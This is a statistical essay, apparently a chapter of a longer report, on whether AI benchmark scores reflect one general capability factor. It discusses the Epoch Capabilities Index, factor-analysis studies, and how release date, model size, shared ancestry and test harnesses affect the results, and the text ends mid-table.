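The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on the idea of a general factor by giving each model a single number. It currently combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using an earlier set of 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They had 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

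The method adapts item response theory (IRT), which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It predicts each score from three numbers:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%.

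A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with a model's ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ECI is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range.

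The following invented scores show how the method compares models that have never taken the same test. In this example, both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 73% |

Rearranging the formula turns a score p into a distance from the test's difficulty:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Model A is level with the easy test's difficulty, and Model B is 20 points above it. Model B is 10 points below the hard test's difficulty, and Model C is 10 points above it. Model C is therefore 20 points ahead of Model B and 40 ahead of Model A. Model B's two results also show that the hard test is 30 points more difficult than the easy one.

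The scores determine only the distances between models, so Epoch has to choose the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, the gap between Models A and B is also 20 points. With real data, Epoch must also estimate the slopes, which requires many overlapping scores. The current version calculates a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate.

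The method also predicts scores for the empty cells. Model A should score about 5% on the hard test, and Model C about 98% on the easy one. If Model C scored 60% on the easy test, a single scale could not explain the result.

### What a good fit proves

Real scores come fairly close to such predictions. The fitted model in Ho and colleagues' paper explains 86% of the variance in scores. This figure overstates the case for a single ability. Some of that variance exists only because some benchmarks are harder than others, and the difficulty numbers would account for it even if AI models had many separate abilities. The fitted model also has 253 adjustable numbers, one for every five scores. The results for individual benchmarks are more relevant. On average, the single scale explains 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The scale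 also predicts time horizons well, though these come mainly from software tasks.

A single number per model therefore summarises these benchmarks well, but this doesn't show that models have a single ability. The ECI has one dimension because Epoch designed it that way, and Ho and colleagues write that the assumption behind it is "of course not the case". One number would fit just as well if developers were improving separate abilities in step. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

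A researcher can test whether one dimension is enough by checking whether a model with more dimensions predicts unseen scores better. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) ran this test with four abilities, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-ability model predicted unseen scores much better than the single scale.

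Part of the improvement may come from the human groups that the lab included among the test-takers. Most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate science very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. The data were also sparse, with scores in only 6% of the cells. The lab got a stable set of abilities only after adding assumptions, such as that a new release is usually better than its predecessor.

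### Why the estimates differ

Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, report one of the highest estimates. They tested 83 models on eight Danish-language tasks, such as questions from the Danish citizenship test. The first component in their PCA explained 75% of the variance, while one factor explained 95% in their factor analysis of the same results. No single factor can explain more of the total variance than the first principal component, so the 95% must be a share of a smaller amount, most likely the variance that the tests have in common.

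*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) also reports 95%, for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The analysis standardised the columns of a table with 23 rows and ten columns. If each column is a model, the result means that all the models do worse on the same tasks, not that the same models do well on every task.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
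| Epoch AI | Those with eight or more scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | 74% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | 75% or 95% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | About 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread, because scores on similar tests share more variance. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in different collections of tests. Two were enough for the 57 subjects of MMLU, which all use multiple-choice questions, while a collection of 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards needed eight. Ilić and Gignac took nine of their twelve tests from MMLU, so on this evidence they would probably have found a smaller general factor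 with a more varied set.

The choice of harness also affects the results. When *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* added results from other harnesses, the first component's share fell from 74% to 67%. The second component's share rose to 10%, and the study attributes that component to the harness.

Researchers also handle missing scores differently. Some keep only the models that took every test, which is why Krakauer's 90% figure is based on 19 models and five benchmarks. Others fill the gaps with estimates, as Epoch did for its PCA. An estimate based on similar models leaves out any unusual strength a model has on the missing test, which makes the general factor look larger. If the data are too sparse to identify similar models, the estimates may instead add noise and make the factor look smaller.

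*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) filled the gaps in a table of 84 models' scores on 133 benchmarks, calculated each model's position on the first component, and then compared these positions with only the real scores. All but two benchmarks correlated positively with the first component, so the general pattern is not a product of the filled-in numbers. However, two components predicted held-out scores better than one.

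The share of variance that the first component explains can depend heavily on the range of models tested. For example, ten tests might each depend on general ability and on a separate skill with a variance of 1. In a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models, general ability might have a variance of 4. Any two tests would then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, and the first component would explain 82% of the variance. Among recent leading models, which are much closer together, general ability might have a variance of only 1. The correlations would then fall to 0.5 and the first component's share to 55%, although the tests and the skills they require would be the same. Epoch's lower figure may partly reflect a narrower range of models, because models with at least eight scores on benchmarks created since 2023 are likely to be fairly recent.

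### Few of the tests involve computer use

The evidence for a dominant factor comes almost entirely from tasks other than computer use. None of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks or Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests requires a model to operate software. Haznitrama and colleagues include Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, which come closer, but the model works through text in both. Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks do include two tests of desktop work, OSWorld and OSUniverse, as well as The Agent Company, which simulates office jobs.

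As in the earlier four-test example, a large first component can hide a separate computer-use skill, and the skill is even harder to notice when there are so few desktop tests. Suppose 36 benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.7, and two desktop tests correlate at 0.8 with each other but at only 0.4 with the rest. The first component would explain 68% of the total variance but only 25% of the variance in the desktop tests. If the desktop tests instead correlated at 0.7 with each other and with the rest, both figures would be 71%.

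## How the choice of models inflates the correlations

AI models from 2026 are better than models from 2021 at almost everything. If a study includes both, almost any two skills will correlate, even if they have nothing in common except that both have improved with time.

### Release date

Suppose that mathematics and computer use both improve by one unit a year. Each model also lies somewhat above or below the trend in each skill, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its deviation in one skill gives no hint of its deviation in the other. A researcher collects models spread evenly over T years. The spread of release dates adds a variance of T²/12 to both skills, and the deviations add another 0.5², or 0.25, to each skill separately. Only the variance from release dates is shared, so the correlation is

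r = (T²/12) / (T²/12 + 0.25)

Over five years this comes to 2.08/2.33, or 0.89, and over half a year to 0.02/0.27, or 0.08. If five unrelated skills of this kind were measured over five years, the first component would explain 91% of the variance, about as much as Krakauer found for five real benchmarks.

The correlations change if the skills do have something in common. The last column below shows them when half of each model's deviation from the trend is the same in both skills.

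| Release dates cover | Correlation if deviations are unrelated | Correlation if half the variance of the deviations is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2 years | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Half a year | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The two cases are barely distinguishable in a sample of models released over five years but clearly distinguishable in a sample from half a year. However, there may be few models from so short a period with scores on both tests. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.87, which is compatible with either case.

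Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlation matrix. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has estimated time horizons for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart rank in much the same order on almost any test, so the time horizons correlate highly with other benchmarks that cover many years. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and other benchmarks may well rank some of those differently. Epoch adds that testers do not choose models at random.

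A researcher can correct for release date by fitting a trend to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model scores above or below the trend. In the invented example, these differences would correlate at 0 if the skills were unrelated and at 0.5 if they shared half their variance, whatever period the models covered.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) corrected for release date in a set of benchmarks that included tests of economically useful work. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the first factor. After the correction, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points narrowly missed the threshold that the study had set in advance for a substantial drop. When the study counted each base model once, instead of counting its configurations separately, the drop was 24.1 points.

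In the main analysis, the first factor remained larger than all the others combined. But both percentages are shares of what the tests have in common, and the correction probably shrinks that total too. The percentages therefore don't show how strongly the tests still correlate.

### Model size

Release date stands in for several changes. Newer models often have more parameters (the values a model learns in training), and developers train them on more text with better methods. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that benchmark scores depended most on release date and number of parameters. The amount of training text also grew, from about 1 trillion tokens (word fragments) for the first Llama model to about 15 trillion for the latest models.

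Kearns examined the effect of size in 4,395 open (downloadable) models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and recognising a shape from the code that draws it. Size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted by size from each model's actual score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

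Model size therefore accounts for some of the positive manifold, but much of it remains. The remaining 0.48 may still include other effects of scale and time. A small recent model can outperform a large old one because it was trained on far more text, and correcting only for the number of parameters doesn't remove this effect.

Kearns then built what he calls the structured capabilities model, which separates size from capability:

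capability = w·log(size) + u

adjusted score = a·capability + e

Here w is the effect of size on the capability, and u is the part of the capability that size does not explain. As in ordinary factor analysis, a is a task's loading and e is whatever affects that task alone. The adjustment to the scores allows for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow. There are five capabilities, the number that parallel analysis suggested.

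The table compares this model with two simpler versions. Fit error (RMSEA) measures how badly a model reproduces the observed correlations. By convention, a value up to 0.10 is acceptable and up to 0.06 is excellent.

| Scores | Size included? | Largest factor | Second factor | Third factor | Fit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% | 16% | – | 0.088 |
| Adjusted | No | 41% | 37% | 14% | 0.062 |
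| Adjusted | Yes | 41% | 36% | 14% | 0.068 |

In the ordinary analysis of raw scores, one factor explains 72% of the common variance. In the structured capabilities model, two factors explain similar shares and a third explains less. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in the raw scores is a proxy for model size and calls it "illusory". He makes the same argument about Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

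The middle row weakens this argument, because adjusting the scores splits the dominant factor in almost the same way when size is left out. The split therefore comes almost entirely from the S-shaped curve. All three of the larger factors also increase with size, which alone would make them correlate with each other at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. A general factor could therefore still underlie them.

Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor, so the factor was not merely a measure of size.

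The version without size reproduces the correlations slightly better, as the last column shows, but the version with size does better on AIC and BIC. Both measure how likely a statistical model makes the data, with a penalty for complexity. Including size lowers AIC from 222,038 to 218,743, and lower is better.

Kearns also tested how well the structured capabilities model predicts scores. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the AI models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how those scores related to the capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone.

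The structured model's improvement over principal components could easily be chance (p = 0.64). It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, and 19 coin tosses give at least 12 heads about 18% of the time. About 70% of its average advantage comes from one task, which involves working out when someone could have gone somewhere. Both methods beat size alone by a much larger margin, so an AI model's results on other tasks evidently provide information about its abilities that its size does not.

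### Models with shared ancestors

Most models on a public leaderboard are related to one another. Developers download a base model such as Llama or Qwen, train it a little further, merge it with another model or compress it, and submit the result as a new entry. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, because thousands of entries can come from a small number of independent models.

Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 entries and two benchmarks correlate at 0.7. If the entries were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.67 to 0.73. If they were all near-copies of ten base models, the evidence would be closer to that from a study of ten models, where the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92. A strength or weakness of one popular base model can then look like a general pattern across AI models. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates for this reason.

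Hardy and colleagues instead kept the related models in their sample and estimated how much the models' origins affected their scores. Differences between the contributors who submitted the models accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores. The contributor effect includes differences in training data, tuning and documentation that the leaderboard doesn't record. A model's architecture accounted for about 4%, and its type of post-training for about 2%. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for the largest share, 43%.

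They then estimated how the general factor and the six benchmark-specific factors change with size, after allowing for contributors and post-training. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. This effect was very consistent, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, compared with only 0.53 for the relation between size and raw leaderboard scores. So the general factor tracks size, as Kearns argued.

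The same tenfold increase in size also raised the specific factor for the MMLU-Pro knowledge test by 0.52 units beyond what the general factor explained, though less consistently. It had almost no effect on the specific factors for the other five benchmarks, which cover reasoning, mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. Large models therefore have an extra advantage in knowledge, so two knowledge tests would correlate more strongly in a sample with a wide range of sizes than in one where all the models were about the same size.

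The corrections changed the top of the leaderboard much more than the overall order. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed there. But the two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the original top 1% stayed in the top 10%. Scores at the top may be so close together that small adjustments change many models' ranks. A leaderboard can evidently separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which is best.

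### Skills that every model has, or lacks

A wide range of models inflates correlations, but a narrow range can hide a capability altogether. The ADeLe Team, which has developed an alternative way to evaluate AI models, objects that factor analysis of benchmark scores misses capabilities that most models of a generation share, or that most of them lack, because these do not explain differences between the models. Similarly, if every student in a class can swim, or none can, they all get the same mark on a swimming test, and factor analysis will not find a swimming factor.

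ARC Prize's results table shows how much a correlation can depend on the range of models tested. It has 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the games of ARC-AGI-3. Across all 19, the two scores correlate at 0.77. Nine entries score below 82% on ARC-AGI-2, and all nine score about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3. Among these, the correlation is only 0.27. Someone who tested only these weaker models might conclude that solving puzzles and learning games are largely separate skills.

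On the older ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, seven of the 19 entries score exactly 98.5%, while their scores on ARC-AGI-3 range from 35% to 100%. A correlation can't be calculated for these seven models alone, because their identical ARC-AGI-1 scores would make the formula divide by zero.

Restricted range may also explain an odd result in Krakauer's data. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, and Krakauer suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But by the time MMLU-Pro appeared in 2024, three years after HumanEval, leading models already solved most of HumanEval's problems. The models tested on both benchmarks probably had similar HumanEval scores, and there may have been as few as five of them.

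The same effect could make computer use appear as a separate factor and then disappear, even if its relation to other skills never changes. When no model can operate a desktop, a desktop test shows no differences between models. Once some developers' models learn to do it and others' do not, computer use may stand out as a factor. When every leading model scores close to 100%, the factor disappears. OSWorld-Verified may be approaching this last stage, since the best agents already score around 90% on it.

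Psychologists have less trouble with this because the structure of human abilities changes little over time. The ADeLe Team calls this condition population stability and argues that AI lacks it because developers keep releasing models with new capabilities. Earlier studies found one, two or three factors, and the team attributes this disagreement partly to the studies' different populations of models and partly to their narrow sets of tests. This is plausible, but the studies differed in both respects, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more.

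The same objection applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ADeLe Team points out that a model's position on such a scale depends on which other models and benchmarks are included, and these change every few months. Epoch fixes the positions of two models, but new data can still move the rest.

### The harness

A whole generation of models can seem to lack a skill because of how testers run them. In July 2026, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of that game in OpenAI's own harness. The difference came from two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and one that condensed long histories to fit its context window.

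ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, and the model must write down anything it needs to remember. The other, the provider adapter, uses the memory features each developer built for its own models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

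ARC Prize argues that the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer intended for it. A correlation calculated from a mixture of the two kinds of score would partly measure differences between harnesses. This may affect the 0.77 above, because ARC Prize's table gives the adapter result for GPT-6.2.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the contributions of model and harness separately. They use four benchmarks in which AI agents write or repair software, and extend item response theory, the method behind the ECI, with an extra term:

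probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + H − D))

M is the model's ability, H is the harness's contribution, and D is the task's difficulty. If an agent succeeds half the time, moving its model to a harness one unit better raises its chance of success to 73%.

The method can separate the effects of models and harnesses because some models were run in more than one harness and some harnesses were used with more than one model. Ge and colleagues could therefore predict how an agent would do when its model and harness each appeared in the data but never together. These predictions were significantly better than using each task's average success rate.

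The formula assumes that a harness helps every model equally, but ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that this is not always true. At the highest effort setting, the adapter raised the model's score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a gain of 3.7 units. The same gain at low effort would have raised its score from 17.5% to about 90%, but the score rose to 98.0%. This check is rough because the formula applies to success on single tasks, while ARC-AGI-3 also scores how efficiently a model plays. Still, it suggests that good memory features may help most when a model does little reasoning at each step.

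Harnesses can strengthen or weaken correlations. If each company runs its models in its own harness on every agent benchmark, a good harness raises all of that company's scores together, which looks like a general ability. Changing the harness from one benchmark to the next adds noise and weakens the correlations, as apparently happened in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*.

The scoring method can have a similar effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI model to judge answers predicted their similarity better than whether they tested the same concept. To check whether one particular judge was responsible, the researchers rescored four benchmarks with another and got essentially the same result. A factor shared by AI-judged benchmarks may therefore partly reflect skill at writing answers that AI judges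 rate highly.

### Does a general factor survive?

Researchers who believe in a general factor can reply that it remains after several of these corrections. In *One Capability or Many?*, scores on tests of economically useful work still depended mainly on the first factor after the correction for release date. Hardy and colleagues call the general factor "real and stable" because it appeared whichever questions they sampled from the benchmarks. Even their statistical models that included a general factor underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate, which would be very hard to explain if the abilities were entirely separate.

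A correction can also make the correlations too low. Suppose that larger models are better at both mathematics and computer use because size improves some form of reasoning that both require. Subtracting the effect of size would then remove much of the general ability the researcher wanted to find. But size might equally improve the two skills in separate ways, for instance by giving a model room for more mathematical facts and more knowledge of software menus, and then the subtraction would be right. Both explanations predict the same fall in the correlations, so Kearns's drop from 0.64 to 0.48 doesn't show which is correct.

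The corrections also come from different studies, none of which adjusts for release date, size, ancestry and harness together. The two largest studies, by Kearns and by Hardy and colleagues, use only text-based tests of open models.

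## What remains after the general factor

Two models can reach almost the same general score with quite different strengths. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of 157, and a Google model from two months earlier has 156. Epoch AI's page on Opus 4.7 compares their results on individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Domain | Claude Opus 4.7 | Google's model |
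|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Software engineering | 43% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 83% | 76% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 32% | 27% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Factual knowledge | 52% | 74% |

The Google model is far behind on one coding test and far ahead on factual knowledge. Gaps like these suggest separate abilities only if they form a consistent pattern across many models.

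### Agentic work against vision and hard mathematics

Epoch AI found a weak pattern of this kind in late 2025, in the PCA whose first component explained about half of the variance. These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office jobs | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop work | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop work | 0.35 |
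| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting a ball's path from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

These seven account for 81% of the sum of the squared weights. A model with a high score on this component is better at office and desktop tasks than its general level would suggest, and worse at video questions and the hardest mathematics. It may still be good at mathematics, because the first component has positive weights on every benchmark.

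Ho and colleagues describe the component as strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics, but the weights fit the label "agentic work" better than "coding". SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of software repair, is not among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights in either direction, so its weight must lie between -0.26 and 0.26.

The weights of the vision tests have surprising signs, because desktop work also requires an agent to interpret images of the screen. If visual ability had mainly determined OSWorld scores, OSWorld and VideoMME should have had weights of the same sign. The models that were relatively good at desktop work evidently had some other advantage, such as more training in carrying out long sequences of actions.

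In Epoch's analysis, the five models with the highest scores on the component all come from Anthropic: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest scores all come from OpenAI and include GPT-5, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

This makes the component hard to interpret, because related models from two companies provide much less evidence than independent ones would. Agentic skill and weak vision may go together in these data only because Anthropic worked harder on agents than on images. If another developer had worked hard on both, the same tests might have produced a different second component, or none.

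Epoch's estimates of missing scores add to the doubt. Epoch based each estimate on five similar models. If these often came from the same developer as the model with the missing score, the estimates would make each company's models look more alike than they are.

The second component was of borderline significance, though parallel analysis is a harsh test for any factor that follows a very large one. It is best treated as a plausible sign that agentic work is a partly separate capability. The evidence comes from one set of models, in which differences in skill are almost impossible to distinguish from differences between developers.

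### Coding and mathematics on the ECI scale

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a more direct way to look for strengths and weaknesses. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then finds the capability that best fits a model's scores on the benchmarks from one domain, such as mathematics.

For example, suppose a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a general ECI of 155 should score about 62% on it. If the model scores 73% instead, its capability on this benchmark is 160, the level at which the formula predicts that score. With several mathematics benchmarks, Epoch chooses the value that minimizes the squared errors. A Math-ECI of 160 therefore means that the model does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

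Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that most generations of Claude overperform at software engineering. The deficit in mathematics may be shrinking. The Math-ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general ECIs, while earlier models had larger gaps.

By September the leading models still had different profiles, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general ECI, 170 on the Math-ECI and 164 on the software-engineering ECI. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on the general ECI, at 164, but higher on the software-engineering ECI, at 167.

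These gaps are small compared with the general progress of AI. The scale is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Those models came out a little over a year apart, so at that pace Fable 5.1's three-point surplus equals about two months of progress. But small gaps can matter in practice. GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering are six points apart, and according to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon when the index launched.

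Some domain scores rest on very little data. Epoch requires results from only two benchmarks for a domain score, compared with four for the general index. To calculate a 90% interval, it repeatedly samples, with replacement, from the model's results in that domain. With only two results, half of the samples contain both, a quarter contain only the first and a quarter only the second. The interval then reflects how much the two benchmarks disagree, but not how much a third might change the score.

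The domain scores also cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at coding. Suppose that in one year the best model's general ECI rises from 145 to 155, while its score on a mathematics benchmark of difficulty 150 rises from 27% to 73%, which implies a slope of 0.2. If mathematics had advanced twice as fast, the score might have risen from 12% to 88%, which implies a slope of 0.4. The Math-ECI rises from 145 to 155 in both cases, because the faster progress raises the estimated slope instead. Over the long run, every domain therefore appears to improve at the pace of the general index.

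The method can still detect a sudden jump, or one company's models catching up with the rest, as Claude's seem to have done in mathematics. But it compares AI models only with each other, so a high Math-ECI doesn't show how a model compares with people. The domain scores can therefore help show whether skills vary separately across models, but not whether a model's level differs from one skill to another.

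Epoch also publishes a version for cybersecurity. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 and refitted the index before calculating the domain scores. A version for computer use might also require adding benchmarks and refitting, since the original index had only two desktop tests.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Krakauer's analysis divides the benchmarks differently. The first component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of contest problems. The second explained 7% and separated GSM8K (loading 0.62) and HumanEval (0.34) from GPQA Diamond (−0.56) and MATH (−0.43). MMLU's loading was close to zero.

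Krakauer interprets this as a contrast between execution, meaning arithmetic and programming by familiar steps, and reasoning. If so, the contrast splits mathematics, grouping school word problems with short programs and contest problems with graduate-level science.

There is a simpler possibility. GSM8K and HumanEval were the easier tests, and models came close to full marks on them while MATH and GPQA Diamond still had plenty of room. Tests of very different difficulty can look like tests of different skills even if they measure exactly the same thing. In this invented example, five models differ in a single ability, and the two tests have the same slope but different difficulties:

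| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Hard test | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The weaker models differ mainly on the easy test and the stronger ones mainly on the hard test, so the correlation between the tests is only 0.74. With two such easy tests and two such hard ones, the first component would explain 87% of the variance. The second would contrast easy tests with hard ones and explain the other 13%, even though a single ability produced every score. That is almost twice the share of Krakauer's second component.

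Krakauer also removed the trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share fell to 77%, and the same pairs stood out. GSM8K correlated with HumanEval at 0.90 and MATH with GPQA Diamond at 0.86, while GSM8K correlated with GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. Release dates alone therefore do not explain the grouping. But subtracting a straight-line trend does not remove the effect of difficulty, because scores follow a curve as they approach 0% or 100%.

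Krakauer also argues, less convincingly, that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, for example in knowledge at the expense of code. The evidence is that seven of the ten correlations remaining after subtracting the first component from the scores were negative. But this subtraction makes negative correlations almost inevitable. The first component here is close to a plain average of the five tests, and a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, the mean correlation between these distances from the average must be about −0.25. Krakauer's mean is −0.24, so it is no evidence of a trade-off.

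### Has the general factor become weaker?

The title *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* refers to a change over time. Krakauer divided the models by release date and ran a separate PCA for each period, using all the benchmarks above except GPQA Diamond:

| Release dates | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
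| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In the last period, developers began to release reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models introduced a second dimension, with depth of search at one end and breadth of recall at the other.

The first component's 64% share of the variance is based on only four models. With four models and four unrelated tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average by chance. Krakauer gives the second eigenvalue as 1.88, but this must be too high, because four standardised tests have a total variance of 4 and the first component leaves only 1.44 for all the others. The published value seems to be inflated by one third because of the small sample, and would otherwise be about 1.41. Krakauer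 accepts that four models cannot confirm a second factor and that parallel analysis cannot be applied to them. In all seven analyses where parallel analysis could be applied, it supported keeping the first component but not the second.

The earlier decline has better support. With GPQA Diamond included, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, each with seven models. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising, for instance by training some models more heavily on code. But the models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for differences on the easier tests and could alone have lowered the correlations.

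Krakauer also counts the correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro as part of a positive manifold. Saturation may explain why the correlation is so low. Nine models had scores on every benchmark in that comparison, and with so few models the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.69. It therefore supports neither a uniform positive manifold nor a separate coding ability.

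### Four axes instead of one

Ho and colleagues suggested building a version of the ECI with several dimensions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did so in August 2026, after General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* had placed groups of people on the one-dimensional scale. The new version gives each test-taker, human or AI, four abilities (θ₁ to θ₄), and each benchmark four loadings (a₁ to a₄) and a difficulty (d):

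expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))

Here c is the expected score from guessing, such as 25% on an exam with four options per question. The loadings are all positive, so weakness in a skill cannot raise the predicted score on any benchmark.

Statisticians call this formula compensatory because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. For example, a benchmark might have no guessing, a difficulty of 0, and a loading of 1 on each of two abilities. A model two units above zero on one ability and two units below zero on the other has a total of 0 and scores 50%. A non-compensatory formula multiplies the chances of success on each ability, so the same model would score 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%.

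For computer use, a non-compensatory model, in which strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another, is probably more realistic. An agent that cannot find the right button will fail however well it understands the spreadsheet. The lab tried such a model, but it did not converge. A mixture of the compensatory and non-compensatory models converged only under heavy constraints, and it predicted less accurately than the compensatory model.

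Sparse data caused much of the difficulty. Only 6% of the table was filled, or about six scores for each test-taker, so many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted the data equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of ability estimates.

The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first was a strict ordering of the human groups on every ability. For example, experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The second was a looser assumption that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last, by more if more time has passed, unless the scores show otherwise. The runs still produced different results with the first assumption alone, but they all produced the same four abilities when the lab used both.

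The lab compared the versions by summing the log probabilities they assigned to held-out scores. The four-ability version beat the single scale by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. It beat a three-ability version by 191 and a four-ability version without the two assumptions by only 107, so most of the gain over the single scale came from the extra dimensions. These differences are much too large to be due to chance, though including people put the single scale at a disadvantage.

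| Ability | Benchmarks that help define it | Best AI models, end of August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
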